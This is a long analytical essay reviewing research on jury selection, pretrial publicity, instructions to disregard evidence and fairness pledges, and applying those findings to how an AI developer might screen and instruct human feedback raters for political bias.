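In *On the Effectiveness of Voir Dire in Criminal Cases*, Kerr, Kramer and colleagues (1991) tested whether experienced interviewers can do better by watching how people answer. They asked experienced judges and attorneys, who did not have to accept what jurors said about themselves, to make the decisions they would make in jury selection. The jurors they would have kept were no more impartial than the jurors they started with. A developer's recruiters would probably struggle too, especially as they usually have less practice at spotting bias than a trial lawyer.

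In a study of real trials by Hannaford-Agor and Waters, described in Plaintiff Magazine, jurors' own assessment of their bias was the best predictor of challenges for cause, which are requests to remove a juror as unable to be fair. But lawyers and judges give great weight to that assessment when they argue over and decide such challenges. The finding shows that they act on what jurors tell them, but it doesn't show whether the jurors judged their own bias correctly.

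### From mock trials to real ones

Judges have often doubted that mock-juror research applies to their courtrooms. Before the trial of Timothy McVeigh for the Oklahoma City bombing, Judge Matsch trusted personal experience as a lawyer and judge more than research based on "largely simulated trials". This objection has some merit, because volunteers who read one article and watch a half-hour video have little at stake, and the article is fresh in their minds.

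In *Are Lab Studies on PTP Generalizable?*, Daftary-Kapur and Penrod (2014) tried to answer this question with a "shadow jury", a group of mock jurors who follow an actual trial as it happens. (PTP means pretrial publicity.) They used the prosecution of three New York police officers over the death of Sean Bell. Officers had fired 50 shots at a car carrying Bell and two friends. News coverage supported both sides.

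The researchers recruited 115 people in New York, who had been able to follow the story for 14 months, and 156 in Boston, where only 5% knew of the case. Two weeks before the trial, they gave the Boston participants either five or ten articles that favoured the prosecution or the defence. Both groups then took part in six online sessions over ten weeks, receiving new testimony as the trial progressed. The researchers repeatedly told them to avoid media coverage, using the standard wording of New York courts.

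In Boston, 62.8% of people who had read articles favouring the prosecution found the officers guilty on at least one count, compared with 40% of those who had read articles favouring the defence. Among the New Yorkers, whom the researchers classified as leaning towards the prosecution or the defence, the figures were 72.4% and 40.6%. These differences remained after ten weeks of evidence and the judge's instructions. *Examining pretrial publicity in a shadow jury paradigm* (2014), the journal version of the study, also reports that people who had seen more publicity tended to be more biased.

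Daftary-Kapur and Penrod concluded that publicity had the same effect in both cities because the difference was not statistically significant, but their samples were too small to establish that. Even if each sample had divided evenly between the two sides, the difference between cities would have a margin of error of about 23 points, so the effect in New York could have been much larger than in Boston or somewhat smaller.

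The New York result has another weakness. Ken Broda-Bahm, a trial consultant who commented on the article, pointed out that judges could dismiss the result as showing only that people who were biased at the start stayed biased. The New Yorkers chose their own news, and someone who already distrusted the police may have sought out different stories. The Boston result is better evidence that the publicity was responsible, because the researchers chose what people read.

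Broda-Bahm also asked whether the participants had ever promised to set the publicity aside. Daftary-Kapur and Penrod say participants were instructed to decide on the evidence, but they don't describe any such promise. The study therefore supports the first half of the argument, that publicity can bias people through a long and realistic trial, but it doesn't test whether the people who felt able to resist it were right. There was also no real jury verdict for comparison, because the officers chose to be tried by a judge alone, who acquitted them.

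Many of these researchers want courts to change their practice, which may influence how firmly they state their conclusions. Daftary-Kapur and Penrod write that they hoped to convince the courts. Both also joined Bakhshay and colleagues (2021) in a brief to the Supreme Court, which argued that biased jurors may not recognise their own biases. But their work isn't the only evidence for the basic effect of publicity. A 1999 review of 44 tests found that negative publicity harmed defendants overall, although the size of the effect depended on who took part and how long after reading the publicity they gave their judgement.

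### Deliberation and other kinds of bias

Real jurors discuss a case before they decide it, which most mock jurors in this research did not do. Courts often assume that discussion corrects individual bias. In *Your Bias is Rubbing Off on Me*, Ruva and Coy tested this with 495 mock jurors in 96 juries, after exposing some of them to publicity that damaged either the defendant or the prosecution. As in other studies, the publicity influenced jurors' verdicts before they deliberated. In a passage that Temple Law School quotes, they concluded that courts should not rely on deliberation to correct this bias, because it can increase the bias or spread it to other jurors.

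For human feedback, the lack of deliberation is an advantage because raters typically compare answers alone. A mock juror who gives a verdict without talking to anyone is therefore more like a rater than a real juror is.

The kind of bias studied is a bigger obstacle to applying the results. *Case Studies of Pre- and Midtrial Prejudice in Criminal and Civil Litigation* divides juror prejudice into four categories that American law recognises: a stake in the outcome (interest prejudice), beliefs about the particular case (specific prejudice), general attitudes towards the kind of person or dispute involved (generic prejudice), and perceived pressure to reach the verdict the community wants (conformity prejudice). Experiments with news articles mostly create specific prejudice and leave out the gossip and community feeling that surround some real cases.

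A rater's politics are closer to generic prejudice. Robertson and colleagues did not test this kind of prejudice, although they see no reason to expect different results. People have had years to notice their political convictions, so they might predict the effects of those convictions better than the effects of an article they read ten minutes ago. But a juror can easily accept that an inadmissible news story should not count, while a rater like Ruth may see nothing in her politics that she needs to set aside.

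Researchers have since studied jurors' existing attitudes, including in *The Impact of Minimal Versus Extended Voir Dire and Judicial Rehabilitation*, which reports three experiments with 2,041 online participants. People don't necessarily describe themselves more accurately in a real courtroom, even though the setting is more serious. In the case studies of real litigation, jurors played down their attitudes and contradicted themselves when reporting them.

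## Does telling people to be fair make them fairer?

Asking raters whether they can be impartial could be useful even if their answers don't identify the biased ones. If promising to be fair made people judge more fairly, a developer could benefit by asking every rater to promise, without turning anyone away. Judges hope for a similar effect when they tell jurors to disregard news coverage, or evidence they should not have heard.

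To test an instruction like this, researchers need to compare people who received the biasing information with people who didn't, both with and without the instruction. If the instruction works, the difference between the two groups should shrink. A fall in guilty verdicts isn't enough to show that it works, because the instruction may have made everyone more lenient, including people who had nothing to disregard.

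### Warnings to ignore the news

Bornstein, Whisenhunt and colleagues (2002), in *Pretrial Publicity and Civil Cases*, ran this comparison with 202 students. In the case, a woman with ovarian cancer was suing a chemical company over contaminated water. Half of the students first read that other women with the same cancer had sued the company, and that Greenpeace had reported an attempted cover-up. The rest read a neutral article. Everyone then read a trial summary. The judge's warning to ignore pretrial publicity came after the summary for some students, both before and after it for others, and not at all for the rest.

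Among students who had read the damaging article, 79.0% found the company liable, compared with 52.6% of the others. The warning did not significantly reduce this difference. But it seemed to lower the overall share of verdicts against the company, from 74.2% with no warning to 55.4% when students heard it twice (p = 0.055). The warning apparently made students more favourable to the company whichever article they had read, although the judge had not asked for that.

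The experiment was too small to show that the warning was useless against publicity. With about 34 students in each of the six groups, it would have failed about half the time to detect a warning that removed the entire 26-point effect. However, Kramer, Kerr and Carroll (1990) found a similar result in a larger study, *Pretrial publicity, judicial remedies, and jury bias*, which tested 617 adults from the jury rolls and 14 students. Instructions did not reduce the effect of either incriminating facts or emotionally upsetting coverage, and deliberation made the bias worse. A delay of several days before the trial countered the effect of the factual publicity but not the emotional publicity.

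Jurors also have trouble disregarding inadmissible evidence that comes up during a trial. In *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006) combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants. They concluded that such evidence reliably affects verdicts and that telling jurors to ignore it does not eliminate the effect. In an earlier review quoted in *Brain Lessons Limiting Instructions* (2025), Lieberman and Arndt called these instructions "relatively ineffective" at best and warned that they could draw jurors' attention to the forbidden evidence.

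### When an instruction partly works

Some instructions reduce a bias even if they don't eliminate it. In *Who is Afraid of the Pink Elephant?* (Engel, Golder and Rahal, 2024), online participants in the United States listened to about five minutes of deliberately ambiguous evidence against an employee on trial for stealing $5,200 from a company safe. Some participants also learned of an illegal wiretap in which the defendant admitted the theft. The percentages below follow from the odds that Engel and colleagues report.

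| What participants heard | Found the defendant guilty |
|---|---|
| No wiretap | 56% |
| Wiretap, no instruction | 94% |
| Wiretap, plain instruction to disregard it | 82% |
| Wiretap, explanation that it violated the defendant's rights | 83% |
| Wiretap, warning that disregarding it is hard and a request to make an effort | 75% |
| Wiretap, bonus for matching the majority of people who never heard it | 75% |

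All four instructions helped, removing about a third to a half of the wiretap's effect. Engel and colleagues recruited the group with no wiretap, the group with no instruction and the instructed groups in separate rounds, which makes comparisons between them somewhat less reliable. The effect of the bonus is also hard to interpret, because most people who never heard the wiretap convicted the defendant, so a guilty verdict earned the bonus.

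It is not obvious why instructions helped here but not with pretrial publicity. A confession on a wiretap is a single item that a judge can identify and a juror can try to ignore. An article portraying a company as a polluter may instead affect how someone reads every later piece of evidence, which leaves no separate item to ignore. If this explanation is right, telling a rater to "ignore which party the answer mentions" should work better than telling them to "be impartial". But a rater like Ruth, who supports rent control, would still struggle to rate an answer fairly if she dislikes its whole argument.

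Giving a reason may also help, according to Steblay and colleagues, but the kind of reason probably matters. In a 1997 experiment by Kassin and Sommers, mock jurors convicted less often when they learned that a wiretap was unreliable than when they learned that it was illegal. This suggests that some people choose not to disregard information they think is true, because they would rather reach the right verdict than follow a rule. The results in the table fit this, since explaining the defendant's rights worked no better than a plain instruction.

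A rater could make the same choice. If Ruth thinks landlords' groups usually mislead people, she may treat an argument's source as evidence of its accuracy, even after the developer tells her not to. The developer would have to persuade her that the source is a poor guide in this task, which may be difficult if she is partly right.

### Promising in advance

A pledge differs from an instruction because the person commits to something before starting. Psychologists have some reason to expect this to help, since people tend to act consistently with what they have agreed to. Car salespeople exploit this tendency by getting a customer to agree to a low price and then raising it.

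*Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (Sandberg, Neal and O’Hara, 2024) tested a pledge directly. In the first study, 322 people eligible for jury service read about a fatal bar shooting in which the defendant claimed self-defence, and about an old conviction that the judge told them to disregard. At the start, the researchers asked half of the participants to commit to disregarding any inadmissible evidence. They also varied whether the judge explained why the conviction was less relevant, whether the defence lawyer questioned the prosecution's motives for mentioning it, and whether participants gave advice to future jurors.

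The pledge had no significant effect on its own (p = 0.354). The estimate slightly favoured it, with about 5 percentage points more not-guilty verdicts and a margin of error of about 12 points. A pledge might therefore do some good, but the study gives no strong reason to expect it. None of the other three measures had a significant effect alone either. The only significant result came from combining all four, which Sandberg and colleagues took forward as a package. But they had tested fifteen effects and combinations, and chance alone would produce at least one significant result more than half the time.

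In their second study, with 624 new participants, hearing about the old conviction hardly mattered. Of the people who heard about it without any objection, 44.7% voted guilty, compared with 43.5% of those who never heard about it. The figure was 46.5% with the usual instruction to disregard it and 37.2% with the whole package, a difference that was significant only on a one-tailed test (p = 0.049).

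Sandberg and colleagues see this as an early sign of promise. But if the fair result is the verdict people would reach without the forbidden evidence, the package overcorrected. The old conviction had produced almost no bias in the first place. One of the four measures was also a defence lawyer's argument that the prosecution's case was weak, which could easily make people doubt the defendant's guilt without helping them disregard the conviction.

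Engel and colleagues found weak evidence of the same effect. Mentioning a defendant's past crimes did not make people more likely to convict in any of five versions. Yet only about 40% of participants who learned of a past conviction and were asked to make an effort to ignore it voted guilty, compared with 56% of those who heard nothing about one. We would expect this difference if people were compensating for a bias they didn't have, though it would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

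In rehabilitation, a judge or lawyer gets a juror whose impartiality is in doubt to say that they can be fair. This is the closest thing courts have to a pledge from someone with a known bias. Crocker and Kovera (2010) tested rehabilitation with mock jurors in a case involving an insanity defence. They grouped the jurors by their attitudes to that defence, had a judge question them in either the standard or the rehabilitative way, and showed them a video of the trial.

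Rehabilitated jurors judged the defendant less guilty and became more sympathetic to the insanity defence. Biased and unbiased jurors changed by similar amounts, so the two groups remained about as far apart as before, though a judge who looked only at the biased jurors might have concluded that rehabilitation worked. The jurors may have taken the judge's questions as a hint about which side to favour, although a second experiment found no sign that watching rehabilitation changed what people thought the judge believed. In later experiments on civil cases, mock jurors reported less bias after rehabilitation, but it did not weaken the influence of their attitudes on their judgements.

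### Instructions about racial bias

Jurors bring their racial attitudes to a trial, much as raters bring their politics to their work. *Mitigating Jurors' Racial Biases* (Ingriselli, 2015) tested whether the wording of an instruction could reduce racial bias. The analysis covered 362 online participants, who read an ambiguous case against a Black defendant and rated the likelihood of guilt from 1 to 7.

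Ingriselli tested whether three instructions changed participants' ratings of guilt. The first explained that some people have unconscious biases and asked participants to monitor their own. The second asked them to think about their good qualities, on the theory that people who feel good about themselves have less need to favour their own group. The third stressed fair procedures, and a comparison group read none of these. The wording made no significant difference to the ratings overall. Ratings were somewhat lower when the instructions came before the evidence instead of after it, which Ingriselli describes as marginally significant.

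Ingriselli also looked separately at participants who spent at least forty seconds reading the instructions. Those who openly rejected racism but scored high on a test of implicit bias gave lower guilt ratings after the instruction on unconscious bias than after the one on fair procedures. Those who scored low on both kinds of racism gave somewhat higher ratings after the unconscious-bias instruction than with no instruction (p = 0.057). Ingriselli interprets both results as participants correcting for their own bias, as the second group had tended to favour Black people on the implicit test.

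That may be true, but if either a fall or a rise in ratings can count as less bias, the experiment needed an independent standard for a fair rating, and it had none because every defendant was Black. Ingriselli acknowledges this and notes that lower guilt ratings could even reflect a new bias in the defendant's favour.

A follow-up experiment added a white defendant, whom participants unexpectedly judged more harshly. The unconscious-bias instruction eliminated the difference. This is the right comparison and an encouraging result, although Ingriselli suspects that the photographs caused the bias against the white defendant. Elek and Hannaford-Agor (2014) tested an implicit-bias instruction for the National Center for State Courts and found no significant effect on mock jurors' judgements of guilt, but those jurors hadn't shown the usual racial bias, so there was little to correct.

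### Can feeling objective make people less fair?

A pledge could also do harm, because someone who has just affirmed their own objectivity may trust whatever comes to mind, including stereotypes. Uhlmann and Cohen (2007) proposed this after a set of hiring experiments. Before evaluating a male or female applicant, some participants agreed with statements such as "My decision making is rational and objective", which encouraged them to see themselves as objective. This increased discrimination against women, mainly among people who held stereotyped beliefs or whom the researchers had subtly prompted to think of stereotypes.

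A developer who asks raters to confirm their objectivity before they start work is doing something very similar, so it matters whether the result holds up. *Effects of self-perceived objectivity on hiring decisions* reports an attempt to repeat the second of these experiments, which had found that objectivity questions led men with strongly stereotyped beliefs to favour male applicants. The new study grew out of a 2016 undergraduate research course at Hiroshima University. It tested male students in Japan and found no significant effects. Differences in culture or in gender stereotypes could explain the failure to replicate, but so could a weak original finding.

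The larger test used age instead of gender. In *Age-Based Hiring Discrimination as a Function of Equity Norms and Self-Perceived Objectivity* (Lindner, Graser and Nosek, 2014), 1,590 online volunteers evaluated an applicant for a marketing job at a trendy company. The applicant was either 31 or 54, with identical qualifications. Participants who evaluated the applicant before answering any questions about themselves rated the younger and older applicants about equally, at 4.00 and 4.07 on a six-point scale. Those who answered the objectivity questions first rated the younger applicant 4.23 and the older 3.95.

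This supports Uhlmann and Cohen, but the results from another group of participants make the explanation less certain. This group first answered questions designed to make them admit to bias, such as whether personal biases could influence their decisions. They also favoured the younger applicant, by 4.18 to 3.97. Lindner and colleagues suggest that people resisted the questions and ended up feeling more objective. On average, the group neither agreed nor disagreed that they could be biased. Only 47% agreed even slightly, while 96% of those who answered the objectivity questions agreed that they were objective.

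Any questionnaire about decision-making might also have had this effect, perhaps by leading people to rely on their first impression of who fitted the job. Either way, asking people to admit they might be biased doesn't look like a safe alternative to asking them to affirm they are fair. The harm from the objectivity questions was modest, about a third of a point on the six-point scale, but it would still mean that a developer's fairness pledge made its raters slightly worse.

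Lindner and colleagues also reminded half of the participants that the law prohibits discrimination by age, race, sex and several other characteristics. People who saw the reminder rated applicants higher than those who didn't (4.13 compared with 4.01), but the increase applied to both applicants and left the age gap unchanged. They also said that the applicant's expertise had mattered more to their decision and age less, so the reminder made their accounts sound fairer even though it didn't make their decisions fairer.

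### A pledge in a rater's instructions

Suppose a developer's guidelines require raters to agree to this line before each session: "I will set aside my political views and judge each answer on its merits." Nobody in these experiments rated chatbot answers, and a rater who works for months under the same guidelines differs from a volunteer who reads one paragraph. Still, the developer has little reason to expect the line to make raters much fairer. The only direct test of a pledge found no clear benefit, and Ruth already wants to be fair, but the line doesn't help her notice when her politics are affecting her reading.

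An instruction more useful than "be fair" would name the feature to ignore, explain why it is a poor guide to quality, and appear before the rater reads the answers. It might include "Don't mark an answer down because it criticises a policy you support. Check whether its factual claims are correct." A rater can check factual claims without knowing anything about her own bias.

The developer can test whether either version works by giving it to a random half of the raters and then having all of them rate matched pairs. It should compare the gap within each pair, not the average score. Suppose raters give a speech 5 out of 7 when it comes from their own party and 4 when it comes from the other, and the pledge raises both scores by half a point. The gap is still one point, so the raters are as partisan as before. If they were choosing the better of two answers, raising both scores equally would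 not change any choice, so the reward model would learn the same slant.

An instruction that moves raters in a particular direction could do more damage. Raters anxious to avoid favouritism might start to prefer the other side's answers, or bland answers that take no position, and training would then reward those. The developer could detect a reversed partisan gap with the matched pairs, but would need separate test items to detect a new preference for bland answers.

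Developers should also be careful about asking raters to explain their choices after such a reminder. Ruth may sincerely write that she chose an answer for its accuracy, as Lindner's participants said they had chosen based on expertise. Her explanation can still help if it points to a factual error that someone else can check, but her statement that politics played no part shouldn't reassure the developer.

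## Does it matter how the question is put and what hangs on the answer?

Diane Wiley, a trial consultant, describes in The Jury Expert a prospective juror for the Massachusetts murder trial of the anti-war activist Susan Saxe. The juror said she had read all about the case but assured the judge that she could be fair. When the judge let the lawyers ask a few questions, the juror told them that everyone knew Saxe had been there, and that the question was whether she was guilty. But Saxe was charged with felony murder over a bank robbery in which a police officer had died. Taking part in the robbery was enough to make her guilty, so the juror had more or less decided the case without realising it.

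The juror didn't know that her belief would decide her verdict, but she stated it freely once someone asked about the case itself. If other people are like her, a developer could learn more by asking applicants what they think about particular subjects than by asking how fair they are.

### Asking about opinions instead of bias

In *An Empirical Examination of Civil Voir Dire*, Campbell, Salerno and colleagues (2020) compared these two kinds of question in three experiments with 2,041 paid online participants. They also reported the experiments in a journal article, *The Impact of Minimal Versus Extended Voir Dire and Judicial Rehabilitation*. Each experiment used a different civil case: a claim that an insurer had acted in bad faith, a wrongful birth claim (that medical negligence had denied parents the chance to avoid or end a pregnancy), and a malpractice claim over a misdiagnosis.

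Some participants first answered a minimal set of questions about their previous legal experience and anything that might bias them. Others answered an extended set about their attitudes to civil lawsuits, the parties and the relevant laws. A third group answered neither set. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, the extended set included questions about suspicion of fraudulent claims, discomfort with awarding money for non-financial harm, and political ideology. The researchers also "rehabilitated" some participants by giving them a message about setting bias aside and asking whether they could.

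Neither demographic information nor answers to the minimal questions predicted how people judged the cases, but most answers to the extended questions did. Holland & Hart's *Treat Truncated Voir Dire as Useless*, a law firm's summary of the research, reports that the minimal questions explained 0.6% of the variation in verdicts and 2% of the variation in damages, while the extended questions explained 20% and 19%. Very few people admitted a bias when asked a general question, and those who did were no more biased than everyone else.

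These percentages probably overstate slightly how much the extended questions explain, because with enough questions, some answers will match the verdicts by chance. If a third of the participants had answered 20 questions unrelated to their verdicts, their answers would still have seemed to explain about 3% of the variation, or about 9% if the researchers analysed each case separately.

An answer that few people give also can't explain much variation, however informative it is. If 3% of people had admitted bias and all of them had found for the defendant, while everyone else split evenly, the admissions would have explained only about 3% of the variation in verdicts. Still, a question that nearly everyone passes, as in the malpractice study, can't screen out much bias.

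Explaining 20% of the variation corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45. In the earlier example, a developer keeps 50 of 100 applicants, and the 30 most biased are unacceptable. A measure this good would reduce the unacceptable share of those kept from 30% to about 17%, while one that explained 0.6% of the variation would reduce it only to about 28%. These estimates are rough because they assume that raters' opinions affect their ratings as much as these jurors' opinions affected their verdicts.

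A question that predicts verdicts also doesn't necessarily detect bias. People with different attitudes disagreed about the same evidence, but there was no agreed right verdict, so someone who was suspicious of lawsuits may have judged a weak case correctly. It is harder to explain this way why people who opposed damages for non-financial harm were, according to Jotwell, more than twice as likely to find for the defendant. What a victim should receive has no logical bearing on whether the defendant did anything wrong. Either these people's opinion about damages influenced their verdicts anyway, or a general dislike of lawsuits explains both answers.

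Campbell and colleagues also used the specific answers to identify people who might have trouble following the law. These people made up 42% of the sample, and the minimal questions would have missed them. As a group, they found for the plaintiff less often than participants overall and awarded an average of $852,932 less, although a few enormous awards can greatly affect such an average. A developer that rejected applicants at the same rate would need about 172 of them to fill 100 places, and would probably turn away many who could have followed its instructions.

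The most likely explanation for these results is that people are better at reporting their opinions than at predicting whether those opinions will sway them. Suppose Ruth, the rater who supports rent control, is a potential juror in a dispute between a landlord and a tenant. If a lawyer asks whether landlords usually treat tenants fairly, she only has to give her opinion. Researchers can then use other people's verdicts to estimate how much that opinion tends to affect a verdict. If the lawyer asks whether she is biased, she has to think of the opinion herself, recognise that it's relevant, and predict its effect on a case she hasn't heard.

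The experiments don't show which of these steps caused the problem. Some participants may not have thought of their dislike of lawsuits when they answered the general question, and a reminder might have been enough to fix this. But that explanation seems less likely because rehabilitation made people report less bias without reducing it.

A recruiter who gets a candid answer should therefore record it without asking for reassurance. If Ruth says she strongly supports rent control and the recruiter asks, "But you could put that to one side?", she will probably say yes. A recruiter who then writes down only the yes omits the more informative answer.

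### "Able to" or "might have some trouble"

Some trial consultants think people would answer the impartiality question more candidly if lawyers worded it better. Mykol Hamilton and Kate Zephyrhawke tested this in a telephone survey about a Kentucky murder case and published the results in The Jury Expert in 2015. They surveyed 401 jury-eligible adults and put the experimental questions to the 311 who knew about the case. Each heard one of three statements about putting aside their current opinions if they served on the jury, and said how much they agreed with it.

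| Wording of the statement | Expressed doubt about putting opinions aside |
|---|---|
| "would be able to put aside" | 21% |
| "could easily put aside" | 16% |
| "might have some trouble putting aside" | 52% |

Hamilton and Zephyrhawke took the 31-point difference between 21% and 52% to mean that about a third of prospective jurors would misrepresent themselves when they heard the traditional wording. They described the answers to the "trouble" wording as more honest.

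A simpler explanation for at least part of the difference is that some people tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out. Agreeing that they "would be able to" put opinions aside makes them look fair, while agreeing that they "might have some trouble" makes them look doubtful. If 31% of respondents did this and the wording had no other effect, the survey would have produced the same 21% and 52%. That is a large share, though, and if only 10% did it, doubt among everyone else would still have risen from about 23% to 47%.

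The result for "could easily" also counts slightly against the researchers' reading. They expected this wording to bring out more doubt, because admitting that a task wouldn't be easy is less embarrassing than admitting that one can't do it. Slightly fewer people expressed doubt, although the drop may well be due to chance. Agreeing with either the "able to" or the "easily" wording means claiming to be fair, so a habit of agreeing would reduce the doubt expressed under both.

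Respondents could also have truthfully agreed with either statement, since a person who expects some trouble putting an opinion aside may still manage it. The results may differ so much because the two groups were honestly answering different questions.

A habit of agreeing can't explain everything in the survey, however. Hamilton and Zephyrhawke also tested statements about presuming innocence. Only 4% of respondents doubted that they could assume the defendant was "innocent until proven guilty beyond a reasonable doubt". When the statement used "not guilty" instead, 22% did, even though agreeing still made them look fair. The researchers think people say yes automatically to the familiar legal phrase, which is plausible. But the new wording also changed what people were agreeing to, since a juror can hold the prosecution to its burden of proof while privately suspecting that the defendant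 did it.

The respondents never judged the case, so the survey can't show whether those who expressed doubt were more biased than those who didn't. Christina Marinakis, a trial consultant who commented on the article, objected to treating an admission of bias as the honest answer. She pointed out that some people don't believe what they read about a defendant, and that some who have had cancer can fairly judge a lawsuit over someone else's cancer. Hamilton and Zephyrhawke replied that by "honest" they meant realistic rather than self-deceptive. They also said the best option is to let people acknowledge doubts without embarrassment, because nothing can reliably determine whether a person is capable of impartiality. If so, they couldn't know which answers were realistic.

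More admissions of doubt help a developer only if biased applicants make them more often than fair ones do. Suppose a change of wording raised the number of doubters among the earlier 100 applicants from 21 to 52. If 75% of the biased applicants and 42% of the fair ones expressed doubt, the biased share of those hired would fall to about 16%. If both groups expressed doubt equally often, it would stay at 30%. The telephone survey is consistent with both outcomes.

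Hamilton has also tried different ways of asking what people think of a defendant, which may be more useful because people only have to report an opinion. In her surveys, she first asks people whether the defendant is innocent or guilty, then which way they lean if they have to choose. The second question typically reveals another 10% to 15% who lean towards guilt. A leaning isn't necessarily a bias, but a developer that knows an applicant's leaning can at least test whether it affects their ratings.

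### Answers at home and in court

People may give different answers when more depends on them. In 2010, Hamilton surveyed 400 people for the defence in the Kentucky murder trial of Stephen Hall, and 57% said they believed Hall was guilty. When the court questioned 44 prospective jurors individually, only 22% said so, a difference much too large to be chance even with so few jurors. In both groups, 91% had read or heard about the case.

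But they were different people, and some of the jurors may have sincerely suspended judgement after the judge reminded them to presume innocence. Hamilton thinks that many were hiding their opinions, partly because of the serious setting but mainly because of how the judge and lawyers spoke to them. The judge began every interview with statements about a juror's duties, and the lawyers asked questions such as "Are you capable of remaining objective in this case?" Hamilton calls this "prehabilitation", because it's an attempt to correct a person's bias before they have a chance to admit it.

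Hamilton and her students then examined 604 interviews from 11 high-profile cases in the United States and Canada, as she reported in The Jury Expert. All 11 judges used prehabilitation, as did prosecutors in eight cases and defence lawyers in six. Because every judge used it, these cases can't show whether it affected the answers.

An experiment with actors playing the judge and lawyers gives better evidence that it matters how the question is put. Participants admitted bias against the defendant significantly more often when the judge told them that there were no right or wrong answers and that they should tell the truth about their feelings, but didn't mention a duty to be impartial. A developer's application form that begins "We are looking for fair-minded people" may therefore discourage candid answers.

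Lawyers sometimes discourage candour on purpose. Marinakis said that a lawyer who thinks a juror favours their side should ask whether the juror can set an experience aside, and should ask about "difficulty" only when a juror favours the opponent. A recruiter who has to fill many rater places quickly has a similar reason to ask leading questions such as "You can be impartial, can't you?"

### When pay depends on the answer

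Applicants for paid rating work have a stronger reason to claim impartiality than prospective jurors do, because they lose the work if they say they are biased. Clayman and Fox (2025), in *Asking about bias*, note that some prospective jurors may claim to be biased to escape jury service, which works against the pressure to sound fair.

Nobody in these studies lost income by admitting bias, so the studies can't show how large this effect would be. The Hall case gives a rough idea of what concealment could do to screening. If the jurors there held the same opinions as the survey respondents, about three in five of those who thought Hall guilty didn't say so. Suppose that 15 of the 30 biased applicants in the earlier example would admit their bias in an anonymous survey, and that none of the 70 fair ones would report any. If all 15 also admitted it on the application form and were rejected,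 about 18% of the people hired would be biased. If three in five of the 15 kept quiet, the figure would be about 26%, not much better than the 30% expected from hiring at random.

Asking about specific opinions doesn't remove this problem. *The Impact of Minimal Versus Extended Voir Dire and Judicial Rehabilitation* reports that participants were willing to admit attitudes that biased their verdicts, but they had no job to lose. An applicant who guesses that the developer wants political moderates can easily claim to be one. Answers to specific questions could even be easier to fake, because applicants who know their own opinions know what to hide.

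A developer could measure how much its applicants conceal. It could choose half of them at random to answer the questions on the application form, and have the other half answer in an anonymous survey that plays no part in hiring. If 40% of the anonymous group but only 15% of the named group report strong political views, the developer has learned that many applicants conceal theirs on the form. It couldn't tell which applicants were doing so, but it would have good reason not to put much weight on the form's answers.

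### Why courts accept the promise

In *Mu'Min v. Virginia*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Constitution doesn't require a judge to ask jurors what they have read or heard about a case. In *Skilling v. United States* (2010), the Court rejected former Enron executive Jeffrey Skilling's claim that hostile publicity had given him an unfair jury. His trial judge had screened jurors more thoroughly, with a long questionnaire followed by individual questions.

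Plaintiff Magazine's *Challenging legal assumptions about juror bias* (2013) lists four questions that Robertson, Yokum and Palmer based on *Skilling* and used in their malpractice experiment. The researchers asked people whether they had read an article about the defendant, whether they had an opinion about him, whether any opinion would prevent them from considering the evidence impartially, and whether they could base a verdict only on the evidence. They disqualified people only for their answers to the last two. Someone could therefore admit to an opinion, which people can report fairly well, and still pass by predicting that it wouldn't matter.

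The Supreme Court leaves much of this to trial judges because they can watch jurors answer and judge whether they are sincere. This is a reasonable way to catch some liars, but it doesn't help with a juror who sincerely believes they are impartial and is wrong. Courts also have practical reasons to accept a juror's promise to be impartial. Campbell and colleagues report that jury selection takes 20 minutes in some states and can take a week in others, and a court that rejected everyone with a relevant opinion would need far more prospective jurors.

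Stricter screening can also change who serves. *The Sixth Amendment's Catch-22*, an essay in the University of Chicago Law Review, argues that removing jurors who have seen a case on social media would disproportionately remove younger people. This would threaten the defendant's right to a jury drawn from a fair cross-section of the community. A developer that rejects applicants with strong political views could similarly end up with raters who differ from many of the chatbot's users.

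These reasons don't explain why some courts restrict questions about specific beliefs. In *Presumed Fair?*, Johnson (2015) writes that jurors routinely believe a defendant must prove their innocence, even after a judge has explained the law. Yet trial courts in many jurisdictions prevent defence lawyers from asking about such beliefs during jury selection. A juror with this misconception could sincerely promise to follow the law and still expect the defendant to prove their innocence.

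### Who gets believed

Clayman and Fox examined how judges and lawyers in five trials questioned jurors about their fairness. Four were criminal trials in Arizona, recorded for a television documentary, and the fifth was a federal civil trial in California. Of the 107 questions they analysed, those about bias outnumbered those about fairness by almost three to one.

The questioners usually softened these questions. A judge might ask whether anything about a past experience would affect a juror's ability to be fair, rather than whether the juror was biased. The judge was treating the experience as the source of the problem, and by saying "anything" implied that a problem was unlikely. Questioners tended to be blunter in the next question if the juror expressed doubt, and more often moved on to asking about fairness if the juror was confident.

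Some judges in routine trials already use wording close to what Hamilton and Zephyrhawke recommend. Clayman and Fox didn't test whether this wording gets more accurate answers, and they note that surveys with carefully softened questions have had inconsistent results. The Arizona judges also knew that a television crew was filming them, which may have made them more tactful than usual.

Hannaford-Agor and Waters (2004, available from California Courts, 2024) observed 704 prospective jurors in 18 California criminal trials. Their study showed how heavily judges rely on jurors' own assessments. They reported that judges removed 16% of the prospective jurors for cause and lawyers removed another 28% using peremptory challenges, which normally require no stated reason.

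Plaintiff Magazine reports that judges almost always excused prospective jurors who said they could not be fair. Among those whose answers suggested a possible bias, saying they could be fair reduced their chance of removal for cause by 71%. Judges removed only half of the 177 who were not completely confident of their fairness. The same article describes a study of 13 felony trials in which judges removed no one for cause who had said they could be fair. One of them, a prospective juror in a rape case, had been raped as a child. Another had worked in a prison and knew the defendant as a former inmate.

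Both might have been fair jurors, and people who say they can be fair may differ in other ways from people who don't. To isolate the effect of jurors' stated confidence, Rose and Diamond's *Judging Bias* (2008) gave judges, prosecutors and public defenders eight descriptions of jurors based on real cases. Each juror had some possible source of bias but said they could decide on the evidence. The researchers varied only how confidently the juror said so, from firm answers such as "Yes, yes I can" to less certain ones such as "I would try" or "I'm pretty sure I could be fair".

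Judges were more likely to believe that a juror was impartial if the juror sounded confident. The attorneys' own opinions of the jurors did not depend on confidence, but according to Plaintiff Magazine, they expected judges to excuse confident jurors less often. Rose and Diamond also gave the same descriptions to members of the public called for jury service, and the juror's confidence did not affect whether they thought the judge should remove that juror.

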